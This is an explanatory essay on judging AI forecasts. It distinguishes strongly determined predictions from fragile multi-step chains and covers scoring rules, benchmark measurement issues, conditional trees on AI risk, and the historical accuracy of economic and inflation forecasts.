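# Telling firm AI predictions from fragile chains of guesses

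## What makes a prediction firm or fragile

Forecasts about artificial intelligence cover test scores, company revenue, jobs, wars and human survival. Some project forward a quantity that researchers have measured for years. Others chain together several guesses, each depending on the ones before it. Both kinds tend to appear as a sentence with a date and perhaps a percentage, so a reader cannot tell from the sentence alone how well supported the forecast is. Research on forecasting, which developed mostly in economics, weather and geopolitics, offers some ways to judge this.

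One prediction current at the end of 2026 was that AI models would score higher in 2027 than in 2026 on software tasks that a computer can check. Another was that AI would push labour force participation in the United States below 60% by 2030.

### What the two claims need

A software task is checkable if a program can run the model's code and test whether it works. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success, and they can give the reward automatically wherever a program can check the result. Coding and mathematics have gained most from this training, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,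 2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

For the short claim to come true, some developer must release a better model within twelve months, and the test must leave room for higher scores, because a test that models already pass can't show improvement. The claim doesn't depend on what employers, courts or voters do. It also doesn't depend on any particular company, since another developer could release a better model if one fails to.

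The long claim needs much more. The participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 61.8% in November 2026 (Xinhua, *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026). A fall to 60% would mean nearly five million fewer people working or looking for work, in an adult population of about 270 million. The claim has a respectable origin. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists what the rate would be in 2030 if AI progressed so fast that it surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and the median answer was 59.3%.

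For AI to lower the labor force participation rate, models must first become able to do a great deal of paid work, and employers must start using them. Employers must then want fewer workers, rather than the same workers producing more. Finally, the people who lose their jobs must stop looking for new ones, because jobseekers still count as participants.

Each of these steps is a *link*, a point where one situation has to lead to the next. The *causal depth* of a prediction is the number of uncertain links between what people can measure now and what the forecaster predicts. The short claim has a depth of one, or two if the test is nearly full. The long claim has a depth of about four, or more if the steps are split more finely.

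Depth is a separate matter from the *forecast horizon*, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. The number of Americans over 65 in 2040 is a distant quantity with a shallow chain behind it, since nearly all of those people are already alive. A forecast that a border incident will start a war and close a shipping lane by next month has a short horizon and a deep chain. (METR also uses the word "horizon" for something else. Its *task time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time.)

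A *fragile chain* is a prediction that depends on several uncertain steps all going a particular way, so it fails if any one of them does not. A *strongly determined prediction* stays true under most plausible changes to its assumptions, because a stable process or several separate causes lead to the predicted outcome.

A stable process can come from what *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) calls "grind", which is progress made by applying more work and resources. The paper's model case is Moore's law, the long exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, where the efforts of many engineers average out into a fairly smooth curve. The paper contrasts grind with "insight", which requires an unexpected idea, and nobody knows how to predict when one will come. Its example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem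 about prime numbers that had resisted more than a century of work at the time of the paper. A link that needs only grind is much safer than one that needs insight, though a forecaster still has to show that grind is enough.

Adding a step to a forecast can change its date a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a large expert survey in which the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the technology. The wording of the questions probably explains some of this 69-year gap, but the forecast with the extra step also moved more. A year earlier, the median dates had been 2060 and 2164, so the first moved by 13 years and the second by 48.

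### Probabilities and how to score them

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a forecaster expects something. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another has happened:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}$$

The labour survey shows how much the assumption can matter. Assuming rapid AI progress, the economists' median forecast was 59.3%, which implies that the typical respondent thought a rate below 60% more likely than not. But on average they gave rapid progress a probability of only 14%, and their median forecast without the assumption was 61.0%, which implies that the typical respondent then thought a rate below 60% less likely than not. A forecast that depends on such an assumption is a *conditional forecast*, and people who quote it often leave out the condition.

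A *base rate* is how often an event of this kind has happened in comparable past cases. Karger and colleagues point out that the monthly participation rate has not been below 60% since the 1970s. Even in April 2020, at the bottom of the pandemic slump, it was 60.1%. That makes the long claim look unlikely. But the rate has been falling for two decades, largely because the population is ageing, so a month in 1995 is not really a comparable case. Choosing which past cases to compare takes judgement, and honest people can choose differently.

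*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them should happen. Calibration is good, but it can be easy to achieve without making useful forecasts. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

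The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards calibration and informativeness together. Write $p$ for the stated probability, and let $o$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The penalty for that forecast is $(p-o)^2$, and the score is the average penalty over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect, and 1 belongs to someone who was certain and wrong every time. (Brier's original version adds up the penalties for both outcomes, which doubles these numbers.)

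Suppose a forecaster gives the short claim a probability of 0.9 and the long claim 0.2. Each penalty is the square of the forecast's error, so a confident mistake adds much more to the score than a mild one. If only the short claim comes true, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.04, and the score is their average, 0.025. If both come true, the long claim's penalty is 0.64 and the score rises to 0.325, which is worse than the 0.25 anybody can get by answering "50%" to everything.

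It also makes honesty pay. If the true chance of an event is $q$, the expected penalty for stating $p$ works out as

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $p$ equals $q$. The second term is the uncertainty of the event itself, and no amount of skill removes it.

The score is hard to apply to AI predictions because it needs many forecasts with known outcomes, and nobody can score a claim about 2030 until 2030. A single score also doesn't show whether a forecaster who said 50% had excellent reasons or none.

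### Probable, stable and important

A probability of 50% may describe a fair coin toss, or it may describe having no idea. Further study of the coin won't change the number, but one day's news might move the uninformed estimate to 10% or 90%. So besides asking how probable a claim is, one can ask how stable that probability is when the assumptions behind it change. How much the claim matters is a third question. In ordinary talk, people confuse the three. They hear "unlikely" as "speculative", and they treat the importance of a danger as evidence that it is coming.

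The judgement that a claim is improbable can be very firm. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tells of a man who put his chances in a new lottery at fifty-fifty, because either he would win or he wouldn't. His real chance was one in many millions, and no plausible change of view about him or the lottery would move it much. The probability that US participation will be below 60% in the next monthly report is also tiny, whatever one believes about AI. The rate moved by a tenth of a point in November, and even in the pandemic it took two months to fall 3.2 points.

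The reverse happens too. The AI Futures Project forecasts, among other things, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, used to give it a 50% chance before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all judged that it would likely happen in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed things down. Their main new evidence was a METR estimate that Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate.

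Forecasters should change their minds when they see strong evidence, and the new forecast may well be right. Its authors consider the claim probable, but their estimate is not yet stable, because one report moved it a long way and a correction to that report could move it part of the way back.

The loss of several million workers matters far more than next year's test scores, but a prediction about the test scores is much more likely to be right. High stakes are a reason to put effort into estimating a probability, and sometimes to prepare for an unlikely event, but not to raise the estimate.

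The usual way to test whether a conclusion is stable is to vary its inputs. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) did this for METR's measurements in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The uncertain inputs were the human completion times, which METR had treated as exactly known even though some rested on few attempts or on guesses. The time that task horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less stable, since a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

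The two results are consistent. Suppose task horizons grow as $H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$, where $d$ is the doubling time. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, $H_0$ changes but $d$ does not. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of roughly four months, it would shift the date of any given milestone by about five months. But an error that grows with task difficulty could make the doubling time wrong. This could happen if, for instance, METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

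A forecast that survives such variations can still be wrong. Armstrong and colleagues observe that varying a model's parameters tests its robustness more than its accuracy, and all the variations above use the same record of the past. They suggest a second test, "counterfactual resiliency", which asks whether the pattern would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. They tried it on the economist Robin Hanson's model, which predicts the next great economic transformation from the spacing of earlier ones such as farming and industry. The model did badly, since a different climate or less European coal could have greatly changed the dates of those transformations. Moore's law did well, though the test showed that it may rely on a hidden assumption that chipmaking takes place in a free market.

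The short claim that scores will go up passes both tests as long as it predicts only the direction. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, forecast that the best task time horizon on software would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above what the long-run trend implied. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. The size of the increase was not strongly determined, even though the chain of reasoning behind that forecast was just as short.

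### Earlier versions of the distinction

Attempts to sort AI predictions by what supports them go back some way. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, count as a prediction anything that constrains what one expects of the future, including statements that something will never happen. They divide AI predictions into four types:

- *Timelines and outcomes* give a date for a milestone, as in "an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000".
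- *Scenarios* are conditional: if certain circumstances arise, certain results will follow.
- *Plans* are conditional on somebody's decision, for example that scanning a human brain and simulating the scan would produce AI.
- *Issues and metastatements* concern problems with an approach or the field as a whole, such as the claim that AI is impossible without a new theory of knowledge.

The short claim is a timeline. The long claim is also written as one, but its 59.3% figure comes from a scenario. One of Armstrong and Sotala's own examples of a scenario is that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap to run and easy to copy. Turning a scenario into a timeline means asserting that the condition will be met, and here the economists thought it probably would not be. The typology is good for catching this change. It does not measure how firm a prediction is, though, because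 a timeline can rest on a solid trend or on nothing, and the 95 timeline predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed showed no difference between experts and non-experts.

Yudkowsky asks whether each possible outcome is "allowed to happen" or "prohibited", rather than asking what will happen. He thinks few propositions about the future should seem forced, because the future is hard to predict. One of his tests is to ask how worried a forecaster would be about having to write an excuse if the prediction failed. A year in which no model improved on checkable software tasks would require a substantial excuse. A participation rate of 61% in 2030 would require none, and 59% would not really require one either.

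The method works only as well as the forecaster can judge what counts as a single possibility. In the same essay, Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to improve itself explosively would probably do so in less than a week or else take more than a century, because the range between is narrow on a logarithmic scale of computing steps. Lottery tickets provide a fixed list of possibilities, but this conclusion depends mostly on the choice of scale, and someone who spread the probability evenly over calendar years would get a very different answer. Yudkowsky does call this version of the argument "pretty naive". A commenter on the essay complained more broadly that he kept treating arguments that an explosive takeoff was possible as proof that it was inevitable. Showing that an outcome is possible is fairly easy, but calling it inevitable requires ruling out the alternatives.

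## Stating a claim so that its links can be counted

Before counting the links in a vague claim, a forecaster has to decide what would make it true. "AI will transform law firms by 2030" has a date, but nobody could score it because "transform" is undefined. One partner might call a new drafting tool a transformation, while another who still employs forty junior lawyers in 2030 might think little had changed.

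### Making the claim testable

A testable claim has a quantity, a date, a threshold and *resolution criteria*, the written rule that decides whether the forecast came true. For example, the forecasting platform Metaculus uses the number of employed lawyers and law clerks in the United States as the quantity in *What will the percent change in people employed as lawyers*. On 5 December 2026, the median forecast was a 0.5% fall from 2025 to 2030, and the middle half of the combined forecast ranged from an 8.8% fall to a 7.1% rise, according to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026).

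A threshold turns the quantity into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the number will fall by at least 10%. The Metaculus figures imply a probability below 25% that it will.

Manifold's *Will there be 10% fewer lawyers in May 2025*, a question on a play-money prediction market, offers a model for the resolution criteria. It relies on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment survey, and the answer is yes if the published figure is 658,206 or lower, which is 10% below the figure for 2023. Adapted to 2030, the claim about law firms becomes:

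> The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first published estimate of the number of lawyers employed in the United States in May 2030 will be at least 10% below its first published estimate for May 2025.

The Bureau usually takes about 11 months to publish these figures, so nobody will know the answer until roughly April 2031.

Using a different source would change the claim. Manifold's *Impact of AI* uses the American Bar Association's count of active lawyers, which was 1,331,290 in 2023, nearly twice the Bureau's figure. The Bureau's survey leaves out the self-employed. If a firm dismissed a lawyer who then set up a solo practice, the Bureau's count would fall but the Bar Association's would not.

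The new wording also drops any mention of AI. A forecaster could add "because of AI", but then somebody would have to judge why each firm had shrunk. Metaculus instead uses a conditional forecast to estimate AI's effect. Its median forecast for total US employment in 2030 is a fall of 0.94%, but a rise of 0.86% if AI stops improving on benchmarks (standard tests). The 1.8-point gap is a rough estimate of the effect of continued AI progress. It's small compared with the uncertainty, since the middle half of the first forecast runs from a fall of 6.2% to a rise of 3.2%.

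### Drawing the chain

For AI to reduce the number of lawyers by a tenth, roughly six things have to happen:

1. **Capability.** A model can do a large share of lawyers' tasks to a professional standard.
2. **Reliable product.** Somebody sells a product that makes so few mistakes that checking its work takes less time than doing the work.
3. **Permission and cost.** Courts, professional rules, insurers and clients allow its use, and it costs less than a lawyer's time.
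4. **Adoption.** Firms use it for much of their ordinary work.
5. **Change in how firms work.** Firms employ fewer lawyers, rather than having the same lawyers take on more cases.
6. **Measured effect.** The cuts are large enough to show in national figures, even if cheaper legal services attract new clients.

The forecast's date applies to the last link, so the other links must happen earlier. For the May 2030 survey to show a fall of a tenth, firms probably have to be cutting lawyers by 2029, so they need a reliable product before then. Writing the latest plausible date beside each link often makes a distant forecast seem much closer.

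The choice of six links is partly a matter of taste. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* uses only three stages: a capability exists, organisations deploy it, and society begins to change measurably. Even three stages are enough to explain how a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Splitting adoption alone into a dozen steps would not change the true probability of the outcome, but a longer list can make the outcome look less likely to anyone who multiplies guessed probabilities.

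The count is less arbitrary if a link stays only when it could fail while all the earlier ones hold. A model that can draft a sound contract can write legal English, so "writes legal English" doesn't count as a separate link. "Firms employ fewer lawyers" does count, because firms could adopt the product and keep all their lawyers.

If the outcome could happen without a link, the forecaster should mark that link as optional and not count it toward the depth. For example, many places would need new rules before AI could practise law without a human lawyer. But a claim that law firms will shrink doesn't depend on those rules, because a firm could shrink while its remaining lawyers signed everything.

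Links that have already happened stay on the diagram but no longer count. It's easy to cross off a link too early. Law firms already use AI for research and drafting, so "firms start using AI" has happened. But the fourth link requires them to use it for much of their ordinary work, which a few pilot projects don't satisfy.

Two careful people may still count different numbers of links in the same claim, such as five and seven. That difference means little, but the difference between one link and six is meaningful.

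There is some evidence that dividing a question into subquestions improves forecasts. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), this improved AI models' Brier score on news and business events from 0.141 to 0.132. Those events were at most about three months away, so the result is only weak evidence that the method would help with a claim about 2030.

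### When the measure is not the target

The chain for law firms relies on a *proxy* at each end, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing people care about. A score on a legal test stands in for the ability to do a lawyer's job, and headcount stands in for transformation, although a firm could reorganise completely and still employ the same number of lawyers.

The proxies for AI ability have problems of their own. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones, found that the public evidence could not support the analysis, and audited the evidence instead. The audit covers records up to 12 August 2026: 62 AI systems, 12 versions of benchmarks, and 144 events such as releases, test results and corrections, drawn from 27 sources. In simplified notation, Costa treats a test result as

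$$Y = h_v(\theta;\ p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $v$ is the version of the test, $p$ is the protocol (the prompts and tools the model gets), $r$ is its computing budget, $j$ is the judge who marks the answers, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A forecaster who extends a trend in $Y$ is usually hoping that only $\theta$ has changed.

METR, for example, revised its test of task time horizons from version 1.0 to 1.1. Costa compared seven models measured on both and found a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale, so one doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. The same progress would therefore seem to have a doubling time about 17% shorter on the new version. With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the distortion could be negligible or nearly twice as large. Costa estimates that reliably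 detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 shared models.

The slope relating scores on two tests can depend on the scale used. For six models tested on both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 using log-odds, 1.31 using raw percentages and 1.98 using logarithms. Results can also depend on the test protocol. Costa cites experiments in which measurements of a model's behaviour changed with the order of the questions, and in which the same answers got different marks when researchers replaced the AI judge.

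The evidence also comes from very few sources. METR's programme supplied 52 of the 71 substantive measurements (73%), and by a standard index of concentration, the whole set was equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources. The audit includes METR results at two success rates for 26 systems, which would account for all 52, so many of these measurements are two readings of the same model. Costa chose the systems partly to study how computing power relates to ability, so the 73% describes this sample and not the whole field. Even with that aim, only seven systems had both an estimate of training computation and a METR task time horizon. Developers of closed models often keep training computation secret, and none of the open-weight models in the sample had a METR time horizon.

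Costa recommends that a dated forecast state the exact target, the test version, the model's set-up, the data connecting cause and effect, how independent the sources are, and how the method will be checked against outcomes. For a chain, this means writing the test version, set-up and source beside every link that depends on a score. If two links use the same METR series, an error in that series weakens both.

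Forecasting platforms need concrete criteria, which usually describe something narrower than the idea being forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that this probably makes their dates for human-level AI too early, because a narrower target is easier to reach.

### Finding the questions that matter most

Even a well-drawn chain doesn't show which link to investigate first. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure this for a much harder question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three *superforecasters*, people with a documented record of unusually accurate forecasts. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction and then named events, at least 10% likely, that would change it a lot. Interviewers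 usually asked about three successive dates. The result was a *conditional tree*, a diagram that branches on whether each event happens and shows the revised probability on each branch.

A team of writers turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers then asked the same eight and 11 experts for more careful forecasts on a shortlist.

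They scored each question by its *value of information*, the amount of uncertainty its answer should remove. The uncertainty in a probability $p$ is its entropy,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1 and greatest at 50%. If $U$ is the final outcome and $c$ is the event in the question, then

$$\text{VOI} = H(P(U)) - P(c)\,H(P(U \mid c)) - P(\text{not } c)\,H(P(U \mid \text{not } c))$$

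Dividing this by $H(P(U))$ gives the share of the original uncertainty that the answer should remove. An event scores well if it has a reasonable chance of going either way and would change the forecast substantially. The highest average scores were:

| Group | Event | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts think the response has not noticeably reduced the risk | 6.34% |
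| Superforecasters | By 2030, AI systems block many people in a country from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% |
| Experts | By 2070, no AI is both generally capable and aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend | 14.71% |
| Experts | By 2070, spending on AI computing is high, experts think alignment is very difficult, and politicians pay it too little attention | 10.19% |

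These rankings are shaky because no difference between individual questions was statistically significant and one superforecaster accounted for most of the 3.55%. That person put extinction at 0.1% and the event at 0.5%, but would have raised the extinction estimate to 10% if the event happened. The event therefore accounted for half of this person's extinction estimate (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), which gives a score of 25%. The other seven scores averaged about 0.5%.

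Questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 scored on average nine times as high as popular questions from forecasting platforms. But the same superforecasters had helped choose the shortlist, which gave the interview questions an advantage, and platforms don't select questions for this purpose. The experts also expected to learn far more from the questions about 2050 and 2070 than from those about 2030, which is discouraging for anyone who wants an early warning.

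McCaslin and colleagues did not require informative events to be causes, so an informative event need not be a link. For instance, the superforecasters would on average have become *less* worried if no aligned general AI existed by 2070. The researchers suggest that the superforecasters took its absence as a sign that no general AI existed at all.

All these scores depend on people predicting how they would change their own minds. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) measured actual changes of opinion, using prices on the prediction market Polymarket. Eight AI models proposed subquestions for 293 market questions, and the researchers compared the average market price in the 24 hours before and after each subquestion's answer became known. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times. Later models may do better, but a subquestion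 that sounds relevant may not move anyone's forecast.

For law firms, whether AI will be allowed to do the work looks like a good link to investigate. In Metaculus' *Lawyers and Law Clerks*, the forecaster Yann Riviere sees a strong chance that lawyers will be among the first to secure complete protection from AI, while Nathan Metzger expects significant replacement if they fail to protect themselves. If both are right, a forecaster would learn more from a change in professional rules than from another rise in test scores.

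### How this step goes wrong

Some criteria prove impossible to apply. An expert checked 100 of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated and found three that nobody could resolve. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources for the other two did not publish the necessary figures. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. A forecaster can often catch an unusable criterion by trying to answer the question for a past year, using only the named source.

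The same trial can also show that a rule gives two answers. On Manifold's page about the Bar Association's count, users quote two totals for 2024, 1,322,649 and 1,355,963. The threshold of 1,331,290 lies between them, so the answer for that year would depend on which release was used. The claim about 2030 therefore specifies first published estimates.

Making a claim more precise can also change its meaning. One of McCaslin's interviewees suggested watching for AI that independently bought more than $1 million of goods or services a year. In the finished question, one way to qualify was for AI products that make purchases to earn at least $10 billion or have a million users. Superforecasters gave that question one of the lowest scores, 0.02%, but this is little evidence about the original idea. The remedy is to ask the person who made the claim whether a "yes" under the written rule would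 satisfy them.

A claim may come true even if a link in its chain fails. For example, a long slump in demand for legal services could cut the number of lawyers by a tenth without AI having any effect. To find such cases, a forecaster can assume that an early link fails and look for other ways to meet the criteria.

People can also divide a chain into more or fewer steps to suit their conclusion. A sceptic may split adoption into eight obstacles, while an enthusiast may treat everything after capability as one step. A sign of this is that one part of the chain is much more detailed than the rest, which usually becomes clear when somebody who disagrees is asked to draw their own version.

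Finally, the probabilities may contradict each other, as those of many forecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' study initially did. If someone gives an event a 30% chance, and gives the outcome a 50% chance if the event happens, the outcome must have at least a 15% chance overall. A forecaster who gave the outcome 10% needs to change one of the three numbers.

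## Checking the horizon against economic and political forecasts

Once a claim has a date, a threshold and a list of links, a forecaster can compare it with older forecasts whose dates have passed. Few AI forecasts are old enough for this, but economists have published forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment for decades, and political scientists have a smaller set that looks up to 25 years ahead. These forecasts generally become less accurate as the horizon lengthens. How fast accuracy falls depends on the quantity being forecast and on whether the forecast requires a trend to change direction.

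### Recessions

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared forecasts of annual growth with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. The forecasts came from Consensus Economics, a firm that averages the predictions of many forecasters, most of them in the private sector. It publishes up to 24 monthly averages for each calendar year, from January of the year before to December of the year itself. An and colleagues defined a recession as any year in which output fell, and found 153 among 1,306 yearly results, or 12%.

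Forecasters expected only 5 of the 153 recessions in April of the year before. By October of the recession year, they expected 118.

| Date of forecast | Recessions expected (of 153) | False alarms (of 1,153 other years) | Average error in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 5 | 8 | 5.85 points too high |
| October, year before | 14 | 18 | 4.82 points too high |
| April, same year | 84 | 27 | 2.01 points too high |
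| October, same year | 118 | 33 | 0.41 points too high |

In a typical case, forecasters in January 2008 expected the US economy to grow by about 3% in 2009, but it shrank by about 3%.

False alarms were rare, partly because forecasters seldom predicted a recession at all. In April of the year before, they predicted 13 recessions, and 8 of those didn't happen. Many of the later false alarms came from forecasts of growth just below zero, when actual growth turned out to be just above it.

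Someone who always predicted "no recession" would have been right 1,153 times out of 1,306. Professionals forecasting in April of the year before were right 1,150 times. Both were right 88% of the time, but neither gives a useful warning of recessions.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its member countries' economies, did no better than private forecasters. In April of the year before, IMF economists had failed to forecast 147 recessions, and private forecasters had failed to forecast 148. The correlation between their errors was above 0.9. Because the two groups tend to be wrong together, their agreement adds little confidence in a forecast.

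An and colleagues consider several explanations without settling on one. Forecasters may lack information. Economic data arrive late, models may be unable to produce large swings, and the shocks that cause recessions may be unpredictable. To test whether crises explained the poor forecasts, the researchers left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, but forecasts of the remaining recessions were about as bad.

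Forecasters may also have weak incentives to predict a recession, because a wrong call could hurt their reputation more than a correct one would help it. Booms provide a partial test of this. An and colleagues looked at 175 cases in which a country's annual growth was more than one standard deviation above its own average. Forecasters missed these booms too, and in December of the boom year their forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low. The researchers treat this as some evidence that information matters more than incentives, although a forecaster who fears standing apart from colleagues would miss both booms and recessions.

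Forecasters may also miss recessions because they revise too slowly. The economist William Nordhaus argued in 1987 that people take in good and bad news gradually. If forecasters absorbed all the news at once, nobody could predict their next revision from their last one. But when private forecasters cut a growth forecast by one percentage point between October and April, they cut it by another 0.35 points on average by the following October. This pattern largely disappeared in recession years, when forecasters made much bigger revisions, so slowness alone probably doesn't explain why they missed so many recessions.

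Economists have similar trouble predicting how long a recession will last. *There Will Be Growth in the Spring* (An and Loungani, 2020) examined 436 recessions between 1990 and 2019, of which 291 lasted one year. In April of each recession's first year, IMF economists predicted growth for the following year in 401 cases. They were right about 269 of the 291 recoveries but foresaw only 13 of the 145 recessions that continued. Always predicting a recovery would have been right 291 times, compared with the IMF's 282. When the IMF expected a recovery and the recession continued, growth was on average 8.4 percentage points below the forecast.

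A *turning point* is a moment when a quantity reverses direction or departs sharply from its usual course. The start and end of a recession are both turning points, though economies usually recover after a year of recession, so a second bad year is the surprise. In both studies, economists forecasting a year ahead mostly predicted the usual course and could hardly tell which cases would depart from it.

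### Growth and inflation in ordinary years

Most years contain no turning point, and forecasts for those years are better, but only a short time ahead. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examines the IMF's forecasts for 2004 to 2017. The IMF forecasts growth in almost all of its 190 member countries for the current year and each of the next five.

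For a typical advanced economy, forecasts made in the autumn of the year being forecast had a root mean squared error (an average that gives extra weight to large misses) of about 0.7 percentage points. The error was about 1.8 points for forecasts made in the spring of the year before, and it stayed close to that for forecasts made up to five years ahead.

That sounds like good news about five-year forecasts, but it isn't. Celasun and colleagues compared the IMF with someone who always predicts a country's average past growth. For forecasts made $h$ years ahead, they calculated

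$$U_h = \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_{t,h})^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y}_{t,h})^2}$$

where $y_t$ is actual growth in year $t$, $\hat{y}_{t,h}$ is the IMF's forecast, and $\bar{y}_{t,h}$ is the average of past growth known when the IMF made it. A value below 1 means that the IMF did better than the average. Applied to the size of the economy, the average-growth rule is a form of trend extrapolation.

For current-year forecasts made in the autumn, $U$ was below about 0.4 in three quarters of countries, so the IMF's work added a lot. In the median advanced economy, $U$ had already reached 1 for forecasts made in the spring of the year before. At three to five years, the simple average beat the IMF in close to half of all countries. The IMF's errors stop growing at that range because its forecasts are about as uninformative as the average, whose errors hardly grow further ahead.

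The longer forecasts were also too optimistic. The median country's growth was about 0.3 points below forecast at two years and 0.5 points below at three to five years. The IMF's full record is probably worse, because Celasun and colleagues left out 2009 and years with major natural disasters or cross-border conflicts. They wanted to study forecasting practice without events that nobody could have predicted, but people who use a forecast can't leave those years out.

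A large error doesn't always mean a bad forecaster. The IMF's growth forecasts for fuel-exporting countries were off by about 3.7 points at three to five years, the largest error for any group. But growth in those countries swings so much that using the average as the forecast produced even larger errors. Relative to the average, the IMF's forecasts for these countries were among its best.

Breitung and Knüppel (2021), in *How far can we forecast?*, tested how far ahead quarterly forecasts from Consensus Economics remain informative. They compared the squared errors of the forecasts with those of a simple average, starting with the current quarter and moving outwards until the forecasts no longer did better. They concluded that the forecasts were barely informative beyond two to four quarters. The Bundesbank's *The trouble with predictions* (2018), an earlier summary of the work, covers the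 G7 countries and the euro area and puts the limit at about two quarters for growth and three for inflation.

Inflation seems easier to predict here mainly because of how statisticians define it. The inflation figures compare prices with those of a year earlier, so each is roughly the sum of four quarterly changes. Three of those changes are already known when someone forecasts annual inflation for the current quarter. A forecaster with no insight could use an average for the fourth and still appear well informed. The growth figures covered single quarters, so forecasters did not already know part of the answer. With this taken into account, the Bundesbank summary suggests that the inflation forecasts contained real information only about the current quarter.

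The same effect makes any forecast of a running total look more skillful than it is. When someone predicts an AI company's calendar-year revenue in October, most of the total is already known from the first nine months.

Breitung and Knüppel had only about 20 years of data at most, so their tests could have missed some weak skill at longer horizons. They also assumed that the long-run average stays the same, and a forecaster who correctly saw it shifting could do better.

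### Forecasts since 2021

Inflation then broke from its usual pattern. In May 2021, with less than eight months of the year left, 36 private forecasters predicted that US core inflation, which excludes food and energy, would be 2.3% for the year. They saw a 0.5% chance that it would exceed 4%, but by early 2022 it was heading for 4.5%, according to Financial Advisor (2022).

Forecasters elsewhere made the same mistake. *How We Missed the Inflation Surge* (Koch and Noureldin, 2023) found that the IMF's January forecasts underestimated inflation worldwide by an average of 1.7 points in 2021 and 3.2 points in 2022, compared with an average error of −0.1 points in 2010–2019. The 2022 figure is the amount by which the IMF had raised its forecast by October, because the final data were not yet out. The paper attributes the 2021 error in core inflation to an unexpectedly strong recovery in demand,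 strained supply chains, a shift in spending from services to goods, and worker shortages. The IMF also revised its forecasts too slowly.

In *Forecasting inflation during the pandemic*, Gourio and Sarma report that US households, professional forecasters and Federal Reserve policymakers all made errors in forecasting inflation between 2020 and 2024 that were about three times as large as the pre-pandemic average. Economists at the Dallas Fed found that the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts and private ones were almost equally accurate on average.

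These forecasts of low inflation relied on a single process that had been stable for years, rather than on a long chain of events. The pandemic disrupted that process. Low causal depth makes a forecast more reliable only while the process behind it continues.

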